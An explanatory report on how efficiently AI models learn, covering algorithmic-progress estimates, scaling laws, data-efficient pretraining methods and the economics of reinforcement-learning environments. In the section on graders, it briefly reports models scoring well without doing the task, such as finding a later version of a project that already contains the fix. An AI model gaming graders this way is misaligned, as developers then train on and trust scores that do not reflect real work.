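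They also think their method undervalues the recipes, because much of the work on recipes has gone into making large training runs possible. Very large models run out of memory, or their weights suddenly jump to useless values, and a technique that prevents these failures may save nothing in a seven-hour run. The experiment also used the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, for every model, so it could not measure improvements in tokenisers.

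The choice of benchmark also affected the results. A text collection called the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because it contains a lot of computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, which don't help much with general multiple-choice questions. A programming test might have reversed their ranking. Patel and Han also didn't test text written by experts or generated by other models, which developers now spend heavily on.

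Patel and Han compare their result with Ho's estimate of a threefold gain a year and suggest that scale explains part of the difference. The two figures also measure different things. Ho's is based on how well models predicted fixed texts between 2012 and 2023, a period that includes the arrival of the transformer. Patel and Han began in 2019 and tested only transformer recipes.

### What "algorithmic progress" contains

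Steven Byrnes is sceptical of the high estimates for another reason. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the improvements into five kinds:

- Changes to the core learning method, such as a better network design. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he puts these at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts accounts for two- or threefold of that.
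- Techniques that make long context windows practical. He thinks they are very important but doesn't know how to measure them.
- Fitting the software to particular chips. This takes constant work, but it has a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.
- Better data, including text from experts and from other models.
- Changes that make models more useful without fitting easily into a measure of efficiency, such as reinforcement learning and the ability to work with images.

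Byrnes uses this division to question an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes doubts that the listed improvements could come to even 3,000-fold over that period, and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, if a developer buys more chips, the share of time the chips spend on useful work might fall from 60% to 40% before its engineers get it back up to 60%. That is a real improvement, but anyone who counts all the new chips as extra computation has already included it. However, Amodei's figure was a guess about the current rate, and a commenter on the post objected that he hadn't claimed the same rate for all seven years.

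As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost sixfold, better learning methods fivefold, better use of the chips 2.5-fold and better training text eightfold. He chose these numbers to give the right total, so they show only that his account is possible. Excluding hardware, his guesses imply a 100-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year, close to the two estimates from retraining.

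Another commenter objected that Byrnes's figure for core methods relied on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that tested six techniques, while recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. One of these, a method called Muon for deciding how to adjust the weights, may about double training efficiency by itself. The commenter also pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their computation, and without distillation or text aimed at the test.

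Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books as its rivals, so better data could explain the difference. He also noted that the most efficient of the three was the oldest, which makes the comparison weak evidence for steady progress. Gundlach's team answered that most of the techniques on the list fell outside the period they had studied. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised his estimate for core methods from 3–5x to 10x. His estimate is still uncertain, but even doubling it again would raise the rate to only about 1.45x a year.

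Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for all these estimates. A commenter argued that it should count as efficiency, since a small model with this training can outperform a larger one without it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times more computation. That was a single gain, and developers publish too little about later training runs for anyone to calculate a yearly rate. Ho guesses that training as a whole becomes about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50 times.

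### The time needed for a thousandfold gain

Small differences between yearly rates of efficiency gain compound into large ones. A thousandfold gain takes ln 1,000 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, in years. If efficiency triples every year, for example, that is 6.91 ÷ 1.10, or about 6.3 years.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
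| Patel and Han | Small retrained models, 2019–2025, easy benchmarks | 1.57 | 15.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small retrained models, extended to 2023 scale, loss | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published models, 2012–2023, loss | 3 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Published models, combined benchmarks | 6 | 3.9 |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest published model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2.5 to 1.7 |

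A thousandfold gain by 2030 would therefore require a rate near the *Rosetta Stone* figure. At the rates found in the retraining experiments, it would take until the late 2030s or later. These estimates assume that each rate continues, which is doubtful for the gains from text. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

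The building firm's repair included only one day of training, so even a thousandfold saving in computation would hardly shorten it. More efficient training could also help by letting developers produce complete new models more often. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run that takes 17 days would take about two days on the same hardware after two years. But so far, developers have mostly used the savings to train bigger models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

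### Why less computation need not mean less data

None of these rates measures data efficiency, and the Chinchilla correction shows that compute efficiency can improve even when training uses much more data. Earlier advice was to put most additional computation into larger models. The correction was to increase the model and its training text in equal proportion, which meant a smaller model and more text for the same amount of computation. Training a model with one trillion weights on one trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as does training one with 100 billion weights on ten trillion tokens. If the smaller model performs better, the developer has gained compute efficiency by using ten times as much text.

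Developers now train models on far more text than they used to. OpenWebText, which closely resembles GPT-2's training text, has about 9 billion tokens. Llama 3.1, released five years after GPT-2, used 15 trillion, over 1,600 times as many. According to Patel and Han, some leading models now train on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla balance would suggest, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

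The 2024 study comes closest to measuring data efficiency, because its formula had a separate improvement factor for tokens. The fit attributed most of the progress to that factor, but Ho calls this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of it to the weights instead. Ho and colleagues also explain that their formula can't distinguish a better learning method from better text. If a developer replaces advertisements with textbook pages, the model learns more from each token even though the learning method is the same.

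To measure data efficiency, researchers have to keep the examples the same and change only the method. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) does this for a model of fixed size. It first measures how a standard method's loss falls as the number of examples grows. It then trains with a new method on a fixed set of examples and calculates how many the standard method would need to reach the same loss. If the new method learns as much from 300 credit notes as the standard one would from 900, it is three times as data-efficient. But if it used ten times the computation, most of the yearly estimates above would count it as a loss of efficiency. Researchers can use extra computation to get more out of a fixed text, for instance by repeating the text or combining several models, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a way to predict how much more.

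### Choosing text and learning a new skill

Better text could still help with capability gaps if developers chose it with a skill in mind. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) tests a method that identifies which parts of an existing model respond most strongly to examples of a target task, then picks training text that produces a similar response. On average across six benchmarks, models trained on this text needed 1.27 to 2.42 times less computation than models trained on text chosen at random or by other methods. The largest reduction on a single benchmark was 3.7 times.

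So a developer that knows which skill it wants can train a model in it faster, as long as the available data includes relevant text. This could help with bookkeeping in general. A model that has read more invoices, ledgers and accounting manuals might also need fewer corrections to understand a new supplier's form, though none of these experiments tested that. But data selection can't teach a model what this supplier's letter code means, because no web page explains it.

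Selection also reduces the amount of text a model trains on, but not the amount a developer has to collect. If a developer gathers a hundred pages and keeps the best ten, training is cheaper, but the developer still needed the hundred. Cursor Tab has enough data to throw most of it away, but the building firm gets only four corrected documents a day and has to learn what it can from each of them.

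## Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Developers who can't get more text can still use more computation on the text they have, by training a larger model, going over the same text several times, or training several models and combining their predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) points out that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold. The building firm is similarly short of corrected documents but can rent as much computation as it likes.

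### What a larger model alone can save

The scaling law from the previous section, usually called the Chinchilla law, puts a limit on how much text a developer can save by making the model larger:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is again the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Since computation is roughly 6 × N × D, a developer on a fixed budget has to give up text to get a larger model. Making the model 1% larger reduces the size term, A ÷ N^α, by about α%. Using 1% less text increases the text term, B ÷ D^β, by about β%. The budget is best divided when these two changes cancel out:

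α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

The size term is then β ÷ α times as large as the text term, so the avoidable loss (everything except E) is (1 + β ÷ α) × B ÷ D^β. Now suppose the model grows without limit. The size term disappears, and a model trained on a smaller amount of text, D′, has an avoidable loss of B ÷ D′^β. Setting the two losses equal gives the amount of text that the enormous model needs to match the ordinary one:

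D′ ÷ D = (1 + β ÷ α)^(−1/β)

With the exponents usually quoted for Chinchilla, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratio is about 0.117, so an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* fits the same law to other text and gets quite different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, but these also give a factor of about 8.5.

Most of the saving comes early, and the rest is expensive:

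| Size of model, compared with the best-balanced one | Text needed for the same loss | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more |
| 100 times | 6.0 times less | 17 times more |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times less | 137 times more |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times less | Unlimited |

The limit applies only when a single model reads each token once and trains in the usual way. The derivation holds B and β fixed, but a different training method could change either one. Patel's estimate that larger models could save about a factor of ten has the same restriction.

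The law is also unreliable when text is very scarce. It adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so it predicts that cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million will harm small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, and found that the cut harmed the larger models more.

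### Repetition, weight decay and ensembles

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation, and scored each model by its loss on other text from the same source. They started with developers' standard recipe for when text is scarce, which is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Both steps helped at first and then did harm. After too many passes, a model with 300 million weights began to overfit, meaning that it learned details of its training text that made it worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes chosen for each. The lowest loss this recipe achieved was 3.75.

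The first remedy was stronger weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight stays large only if the text keeps pushing it back up, which favours patterns that recur over details of a single passage. Developers usually set the strength to 0.1, a habit that goes back to GPT-3. The best setting for the larger models turned out to be 3.2, about 30 times as strong. With the right setting, each increase in size from 150 million to 1.4 billion weights improved the model, and the results fitted a simple curve (N is in billions):

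loss = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02

On this curve, the loss never falls below 3.43, however large the model. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only four points, so it could easily be wrong far outside the tested sizes. The estimated limit stayed within 0.02, though, when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points. If the curve is right, the largest model they trained was already within about 0.04 of the limit, so making it larger would have lowered the loss very little.

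They got further with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Each model had 300 million weights and trained on the same 200 million tokens, but started from different random weights and read the text in a different order. Three such models together had a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as more models were added. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation, which is that a passage often contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models happen to rely on different ones.

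This also explains why the best individual models don't make the best ensemble. When the researchers gave each member more passes and weaker weight decay, each one overfitted more, but their errors differed, and the limit for the ensemble fell to 3.27. Using ever more members and making each one larger lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

They converted these losses into data savings by comparing them with the standard recipe's results on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or just over a billion tokens, to match the 3.17 limit, which assumes an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, gave a 3.75-fold saving.

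An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided this through distillation. They had an eight-model ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-weight model on that text and the original. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, a single model could improve a fresh copy of itself in the same way. The generated text added no information about the world, so the gain must have come from making better use of the original 200 million tokens.

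The researchers also ran their models on three easy tests of science and everyday knowledge, which they didn't look at until they had chosen their methods. The best ensemble did about 9% better on average than the best model trained without strong weight decay.

### Continued training on mathematics

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to improve one skill in a finished model, which is closer to filling a capability gap. The model, Llama 3.2 3B, is a small open model from Meta that averaged 24% on three sets of mathematics problems. Other researchers had already published a recipe for training it further on 73 billion tokens of mathematical text. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 4 billion of those tokens.

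| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, published recipe | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, repeated passes | 35.8% |
| The same, ensemble of four models | 40.4% |
| The same, ensemble of eight models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, published recipe | 39.2% |

The ensembles of four and eight models beat the model trained on all the text. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data (the rounded token counts would give about 18).

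This is the best evidence in the study that a developer can use computation to make up for missing examples of a skill. But the 17.5-fold figure partly reflects a weak comparison. Smaller batches and repeated passes, which are ordinary tuning, account for about half of the improvement over the published recipe on 4 billion tokens. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used the published settings and might have scored higher with equally careful tuning. Strong weight decay didn't help here, although it was very useful when training from scratch.

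Four billion tokens is also a lot of text for one skill. If each corrected credit note is 500 tokens long, the 300 notes the building firm needs total 150,000 tokens, about 27,000 times fewer. Llama's pre-training had already covered mathematics, which is a broad subject, whereas the supplier's letter code is a single unfamiliar fact.

### The Slowrun records

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open contest from Q Labs, a research lab that works on data-efficient training, has pushed these methods further. Entrants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Q Labs took the starting recipe from Kim and colleagues. Several tracks limit the training time. The "unlimited" track allows 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, about 100,000 times the computation of an ordinary single pass over the text.

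The first entry, on 26 February 2026, was a model with 2.7 billion weights and strong weight decay. Training took 47 minutes on eight chips and cost about $12, and the model had a loss of 3.402. The next day, an ensemble of eight such models reduced the loss to 3.264. In early March, a contributor reduced it to 3.126 by training each new member of the ensemble partly to imitate the one before it. On 19 March, the record reached 3.045, and Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion.

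The record then fell more slowly. The 23 April entry reached a loss of 3.001 using 32 chips for 68 hours. It used about three times the computation of the March record and lowered the loss by 0.044.

On the one-hour track, contributors reduced the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 between late February and late April through some twenty small changes, while the training time rose from about 47 minutes to 59. In early March, an ensemble had needed seven hours to reach a similar loss, 3.185. So the training time needed for a given saving in data can fall sharply within weeks, even when the largest possible saving is growing slowly.

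In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed to build an ensemble by collecting many models from a single training run. The updates to the model grow and shrink in cycles. Large updates push the model towards a different solution, small ones let it settle, and the program then saves a copy. Each new copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. At the end, the program uses a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average.

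With 256 total passes over the text, an ordinary ensemble was about ten times as data-efficient as the standard baseline, and q0 was about 12 times as efficient. q0 matched the ordinary ensemble after only 56 passes. Increasing q0's passes to 960 took nearly four times the computation but raised its data efficiency by only about 8%, to 12.9 times the baseline, with a loss of 2.987.

Q0 also did better than the ordinary ensemble on three easy tests, averaging 66.0% against 64.4%. Mandal and colleagues convert Q0's score into a 16-fold saving in data. However, each test result has a standard error of about one percentage point, so this large multiple is based on a small and uncertain difference.

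The lab has suggested that a 100-fold saving might be feasible by the end of 2026. The q0 result, from June, is better than the last record on the May leaderboard but still almost eight times short of that. Going from a tenfold saving to 12.9-fold took a reduction in loss of about 0.06. If the relationship between loss and savings stays similar, reaching 100-fold would require a loss of roughly 2.5 or 2.6, which means reducing it again by about as much as it has fallen since the contest began. Small changes and longer runs seem unlikely to achieve that in a few months, so it would probably take a substantially new method.

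Reported data savings are larger outside language. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) report matching models trained on up to 56 times more data for molecules, and 24 times more for DNA and crystals. These results suggest that the methods aren't specific to English text, but they don't bring a 100-fold saving on text any closer, because each saving is measured against the usual training recipe in its own field, and some fields' recipes waste more data than others.

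### Diminishing returns

Even if these methods work well on 100 million tokens, they may save proportionally less when a developer has much more text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tests this for repetition and for paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites each document in a different form, such as questions and answers or a table. The study trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights on up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text. It replaces D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of text:

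effective tokens = fresh tokens + η × reused tokens

If η is 1, a repeated or paraphrased token is as useful as a new one, and if η is 0, it is useless. The researchers found that η starts near 1 and falls fast enough with reuse that even endless repetition is worth only a limited amount of new text.

The benefit of repeating text has a ceiling, which drops as the amount of fresh text grows. For a model with 600 million weights and 12 billion tokens, the fitted formula implies that unlimited repetition is worth about as much as having five times the text. For a model 100 times larger with 100 times as much text, it is worth only about as much as having 1.6 times the text. The second figure is only a rough guide because it goes far beyond the sizes tested. If the trend holds, a leading developer with trillions of tokens would gain little from repetition, while someone with a small set of examples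 could gain a lot.

Paraphrasing helped very small models more than repetition did, but repetition was better for models above about 190 million weights. The researchers expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion weights or more. However, the paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion weights, and a more capable model might write more useful ones. Paraphrasing relies on extra data as well as extra computation, because the model that writes the paraphrases was trained on a great deal of other text.

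This finding is compatible with Kim and colleagues' prediction that their fivefold saving will persist with larger amounts of text. The standard recipe in their comparison also repeats its text, so the advantage of ensembles over that recipe could stay the same while repetition itself becomes less valuable. They base their prediction on the curves for all three of their recipes, which fall at nearly the same rate as the text increases. Their measurements stop at 1.6 billion tokens, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

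The gains from different improvements also overlap. Xu and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words and had seemed to make much better use of scarce text than ordinary models. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, and the diffusion model's apparent advantage disappeared. Most of that advantage had come from comparing it with a badly tuned ordinary model.

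They then kept the strong weight decay and added one idea from diffusion models. The ordinary model trained on each passage twice, once as usual and once with some of the words hidden, and had to predict the next word both times. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Models of every size improved, and larger ones gained more, but the improvement was small compared with the gain from strong weight decay.

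Training first on artificial data has helped even less. Several groups had reported that a model learns language faster if it is first trained on material with strict rules, such as long strings of nested brackets or the changing patterns of a simulated grid. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* and found the same benefit, a 5.4% reduction in perplexity (a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss). But when they changed the random values that the network starts from, the model without the artificial data caught up.

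Practice on artificial data helped when it was added to the ordinary training and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text. With a billion tokens, the benefit disappeared. When total computation was the same, repeating 100 million real tokens reduced the loss more than any of the artificial data did. Models also gradually forgot what they had practised once they moved on to real text. Stern and colleagues think artificial data might still work better if it were mixed in throughout training.

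*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic view. It proposes a scaling law with two further terms: a penalty for overfitting, which grows with model size and the number of passes over the text and shrinks as fresh text increases, and a bonus for using more models in an ensemble. If a developer adjusts weight decay and the other settings as the law recommends, the loss keeps falling as computation increases, even on the same text. The recommended settings still worked well at 16 times the computation used to fit them.

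For a collection of 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, the law recommends nearly two quadrillion weights, about 7,000 times as many as the Chinchilla balance does. The ten thousand chips in the first section's example would need about 800 years to perform those 10²⁹ operations. The law supports the idea that more computation can keep reducing the loss, but each further increase may reduce it by less.

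### What small models and loss scores leave unknown

Most of these experiments used between 100 million and a few billion tokens, while leading models train on tens of trillions. Q Labs chose 100 million to make it practical to try unusual methods, and calls it an open question whether the winning ones work at a larger scale. Some improvements may disappear, as the gain from practice on artificial data did between 100 million and a billion tokens. Others may grow, as the gain from hiding words did when the models got larger.

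The models are also much too weak to do a firm's accounts. The q0 ensembles answered about half of a set of easy school science questions correctly. A capable model that already knows what an invoice is might learn more from each example than these models do, or it might gain less from repetition because it understands an example the first time. Experiments that start from random weights can't distinguish between these possibilities.

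Loss is a sensible score for comparing training methods, but it averages over all tokens, most of which are unrelated to any particular skill. It falls so slowly with more text that a method that lowers it slightly counts as needing much less data. That improvement could come from predicting ordinary English slightly better, without learning any more rare facts.

Handling the credit notes depends on rare facts, such as a letter code in the corner of one supplier's form. Strong weight decay and hidden words both discourage a model from relying on details that appear in only a few passages. This usually helps, because most such details are coincidental, but it could also make the agent slower to learn the letter code. Researchers would miss this problem if they looked only at whether average loss fell. They would have to put a few examples of a new rule into the training data and test whether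 the model applies it to new cases.

### What the savings cost in computation

These methods often increase computation by a much larger factor than they reduce text. q0 makes 960 passes over 100 million tokens, so it processes 96 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on about 1.3 billion. That is roughly 74 times the computation, even if the standard model has as many weights as one of q0's models. The April record would still have cost only about $4,000 at the price of the first Slowrun entry.

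The same multiple would be impractical for a leading developer. The hypothetical model in the first section took 17 days to train on ten thousand chips, and 74 times as much computation would take those chips about three and a half years. Looking for more text would usually be a better option.

The building firm is in the opposite position because it has so little data. One pass over 150,000 tokens with a model of 100 billion weights takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than four minutes on one of the chips in that example. A thousand passes would take eight chips about eight hours. If a fivefold saving in data carried over to this task, the firm would need 60 corrected documents instead of 300, and the repair would take 40 days instead of 100. With a 17.5-fold saving, it would take about 29 days.

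Nobody has shown that these savings apply to a few hundred documents, and a small batch may leave out something the agent needs to learn. Suppose the supplier also uses a second letter code, for partial refunds, on one document in a hundred. A batch of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one with the code, but a batch of 60 has only a 45% chance. If the code isn't there, the agent can't learn it by using extra computation to go over the other documents again.

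## Teaching a missing skill by large-scale training

A developer that lacks examples of a skill can pay people to make them. Large AI companies fill many capability gaps by hiring experts, building software for the model to practise on, running huge numbers of attempts and including the result in their next release. Nobody would do this for one supplier's credit notes, but a developer might do it for bookkeeping in general, which would improve the building firm's agent.

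### From worked examples to a new release

Suppose a developer wants its model to keep a small company's books. Accountants write tasks, such as entering a month's invoices, along with correct solutions. Engineers build a practice environment, a copy of an accounting program containing an imaginary company's records, where the model can click, type and search. Each task also needs an automatic grader, which can be a program that compares the finished ledger with the correct one, or another model that marks the work against the accountants' criteria.

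The model trains first on the worked solutions, until it can sometimes do the tasks itself, and then by reinforcement learning. In a common method, it makes, say, 64 attempts at each task. If 16 succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, roughly in proportion to those differences. The score doesn't show which steps mattered, so a blunder in a successful attempt also becomes more likely.

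If all 64 attempts get the same score, none of them differs from the average and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and heard that buyers want tasks the model already passes at least 2 or 3% of the time. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones. The credit-note task would fall below the 2 or 3% minimum, because the agent would get all 64 attempts wrong until somebody showed it some correct entries.

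Graders are hard to get right. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about models that score well without doing the task, for example by finding a later version of a software project that already contains the fix. One founder said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of corrections.

Programming is easier to teach than bookkeeping because public archives often contain a problem, its solution and a test. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel (Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel) describe a project that collected tasks automatically. It started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code and kept 21,336, checking that at least one test failed before each change and passed after it. Another project makes extra tasks by putting bugs into working programs. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from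 the code-sharing site GitHub.

The practice itself can be quick. According to Kourabi and Patel, some developers can run more than 10,000 copies of an environment at once. With 10,000 copies and half an hour per attempt, 64 attempts at each of DeepSeek's tasks would take a little over three days. Preparing the tasks takes longer. Contracts with experts typically last at least three months. Foody (2026), whose company Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Developers can reuse an environment for later models, so adding a second bookkeeping skill should take much less time than the first.

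### What experts and environments cost

| Item | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| Computation for 64 long attempts at one task | $480 |
| The same task used in five training runs | $2,400 |

The first three figures are from Barber and Denain. The last two are from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025). They assumed that an attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens and priced them at $15 a million, the rate users of one leading model paid. They argued that developers who spend this much on computation should also spend thousands of dollars on each task. Their company sells such tasks, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The retail price also overstates the cost to a developer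 whose chips would otherwise be idle.

Total spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on computation. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They put OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2026 at about $19 billion.

The companies that supply experts have grown quickly. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion in 2026, double the figure four months earlier, and that 60 to 70% of what it bills goes to contractors. Hornstein and Weinberg put a rival's annualized revenue at nearly $1 billion in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

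In November 2026, Foody wrote that Mercor's network had more than five million experts. Most of them can't be working at any one time. Outlook Business puts Mercor's payments to contractors at a little over $4 million a day, which is less than a dollar per member. If a working expert earned $400 a day, that would pay about 10,000 people.

### How little a pass or fail conveys

An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the grader often returns only a pass or a fail. Researchers measure how much that result can teach in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average at most

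H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

| Chance of success | Most information per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 6% |

A success that had a 1% chance provides 6.6 bits of information, but each of the far more common failures provides almost none. A model that nearly always succeeds also learns little from each attempt, so raising a skill from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes a lot of training.

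The philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, the model receives the right answer after every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of up to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but once a model predicts text fairly well, it gains only about 3 bits from each new token. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at the longest software tasks takes a million tokens, so reinforcement learning offers roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same computation.

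Ord's ratio concerns computation, not how many examples a skill needs. A model can attempt the same task thousands of times, so a developer with plenty of chips can accept very little information per attempt. But repetition can't extract more information than the task's grader contains. If the building firm's agent made 64 attempts at each of 300 documents, the 19,200 results would contain only the information already in the clerk's 300 corrections.

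Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits and that a grader can award partial marks. He adds that much of what a model learns in pre-training has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Beren Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, builds his reply on that last point. He had accepted reasoning like Ord's until he found it hard to reconcile with results. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and it can bring strong gains in as few as ten. Millidge argues that most of the information in pre-training concerns words that don't affect whether a task succeeds, which obscures the useful part, while the little information in a pass or fail is all about the task.

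His best evidence is that training a model to copy its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model feedback on every token. But he provides no figures, and copying only the successes discards any useful information in the failures. Ten updates can also involve a lot of practice, about 41,000 attempts if each update uses 64 attempts at each of 64 tasks.

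Millidge agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning conveys too little information to teach something like a language from scratch. Reinforcement learning works when the model needs only a small change to succeed. Developers therefore start with mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work they want done. So a skill far from anything the model can already do still needs plenty of examples, and reinforcement learning mostly makes an existing ability reliable.

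Ord also thinks that returns to reinforcement learning diminish quickly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Low information per attempt also doesn't explain poor scaling by itself. If every attempt were 10,000 times less informative than pre-training throughout, training would take more computation overall, but each tenfold increase in computation would help as much as the last.

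### Feedback on every token

Several newer methods give the model more feedback than whether it passed. In on-policy distillation, a student model makes its own attempts, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this with the two usual methods. Fine-tuning on worked examples gives feedback on every token, but only in situations the expert encountered. Reinforcement learning covers the model's own mistakes, but its feedback is sparse. On-policy distillation gives detailed feedback on those mistakes.

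This can save a lot of computation. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a student reached 70% on a mathematics competition with 1,800 hours of chip time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. As with other forms of distillation, that tenfold saving excludes the computation used to train the teacher. No teacher exists yet for the supplier's letter code.

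Detailed feedback can also mislead a student. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, say it remains unclear when the teacher's signal helps and when it harms. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to address this by using the grader's results to set how strongly the student follows the teacher on each group of attempts.

A model can sometimes act as its own teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the explanations that failed attempts often produce, such as a program's error message. A copy of the model reads the explanation and recalculates how likely each token in the attempt should have been, and the original learns to match those probabilities. On difficult problems that returned only a pass or fail, the method needed a third as many attempts as repeated guessing or a long conversation to reach the same chance of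 finding a solution. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) does something similar with written critiques. The model revises its answer after reading a critique, then learns to produce the better answer without the critique.

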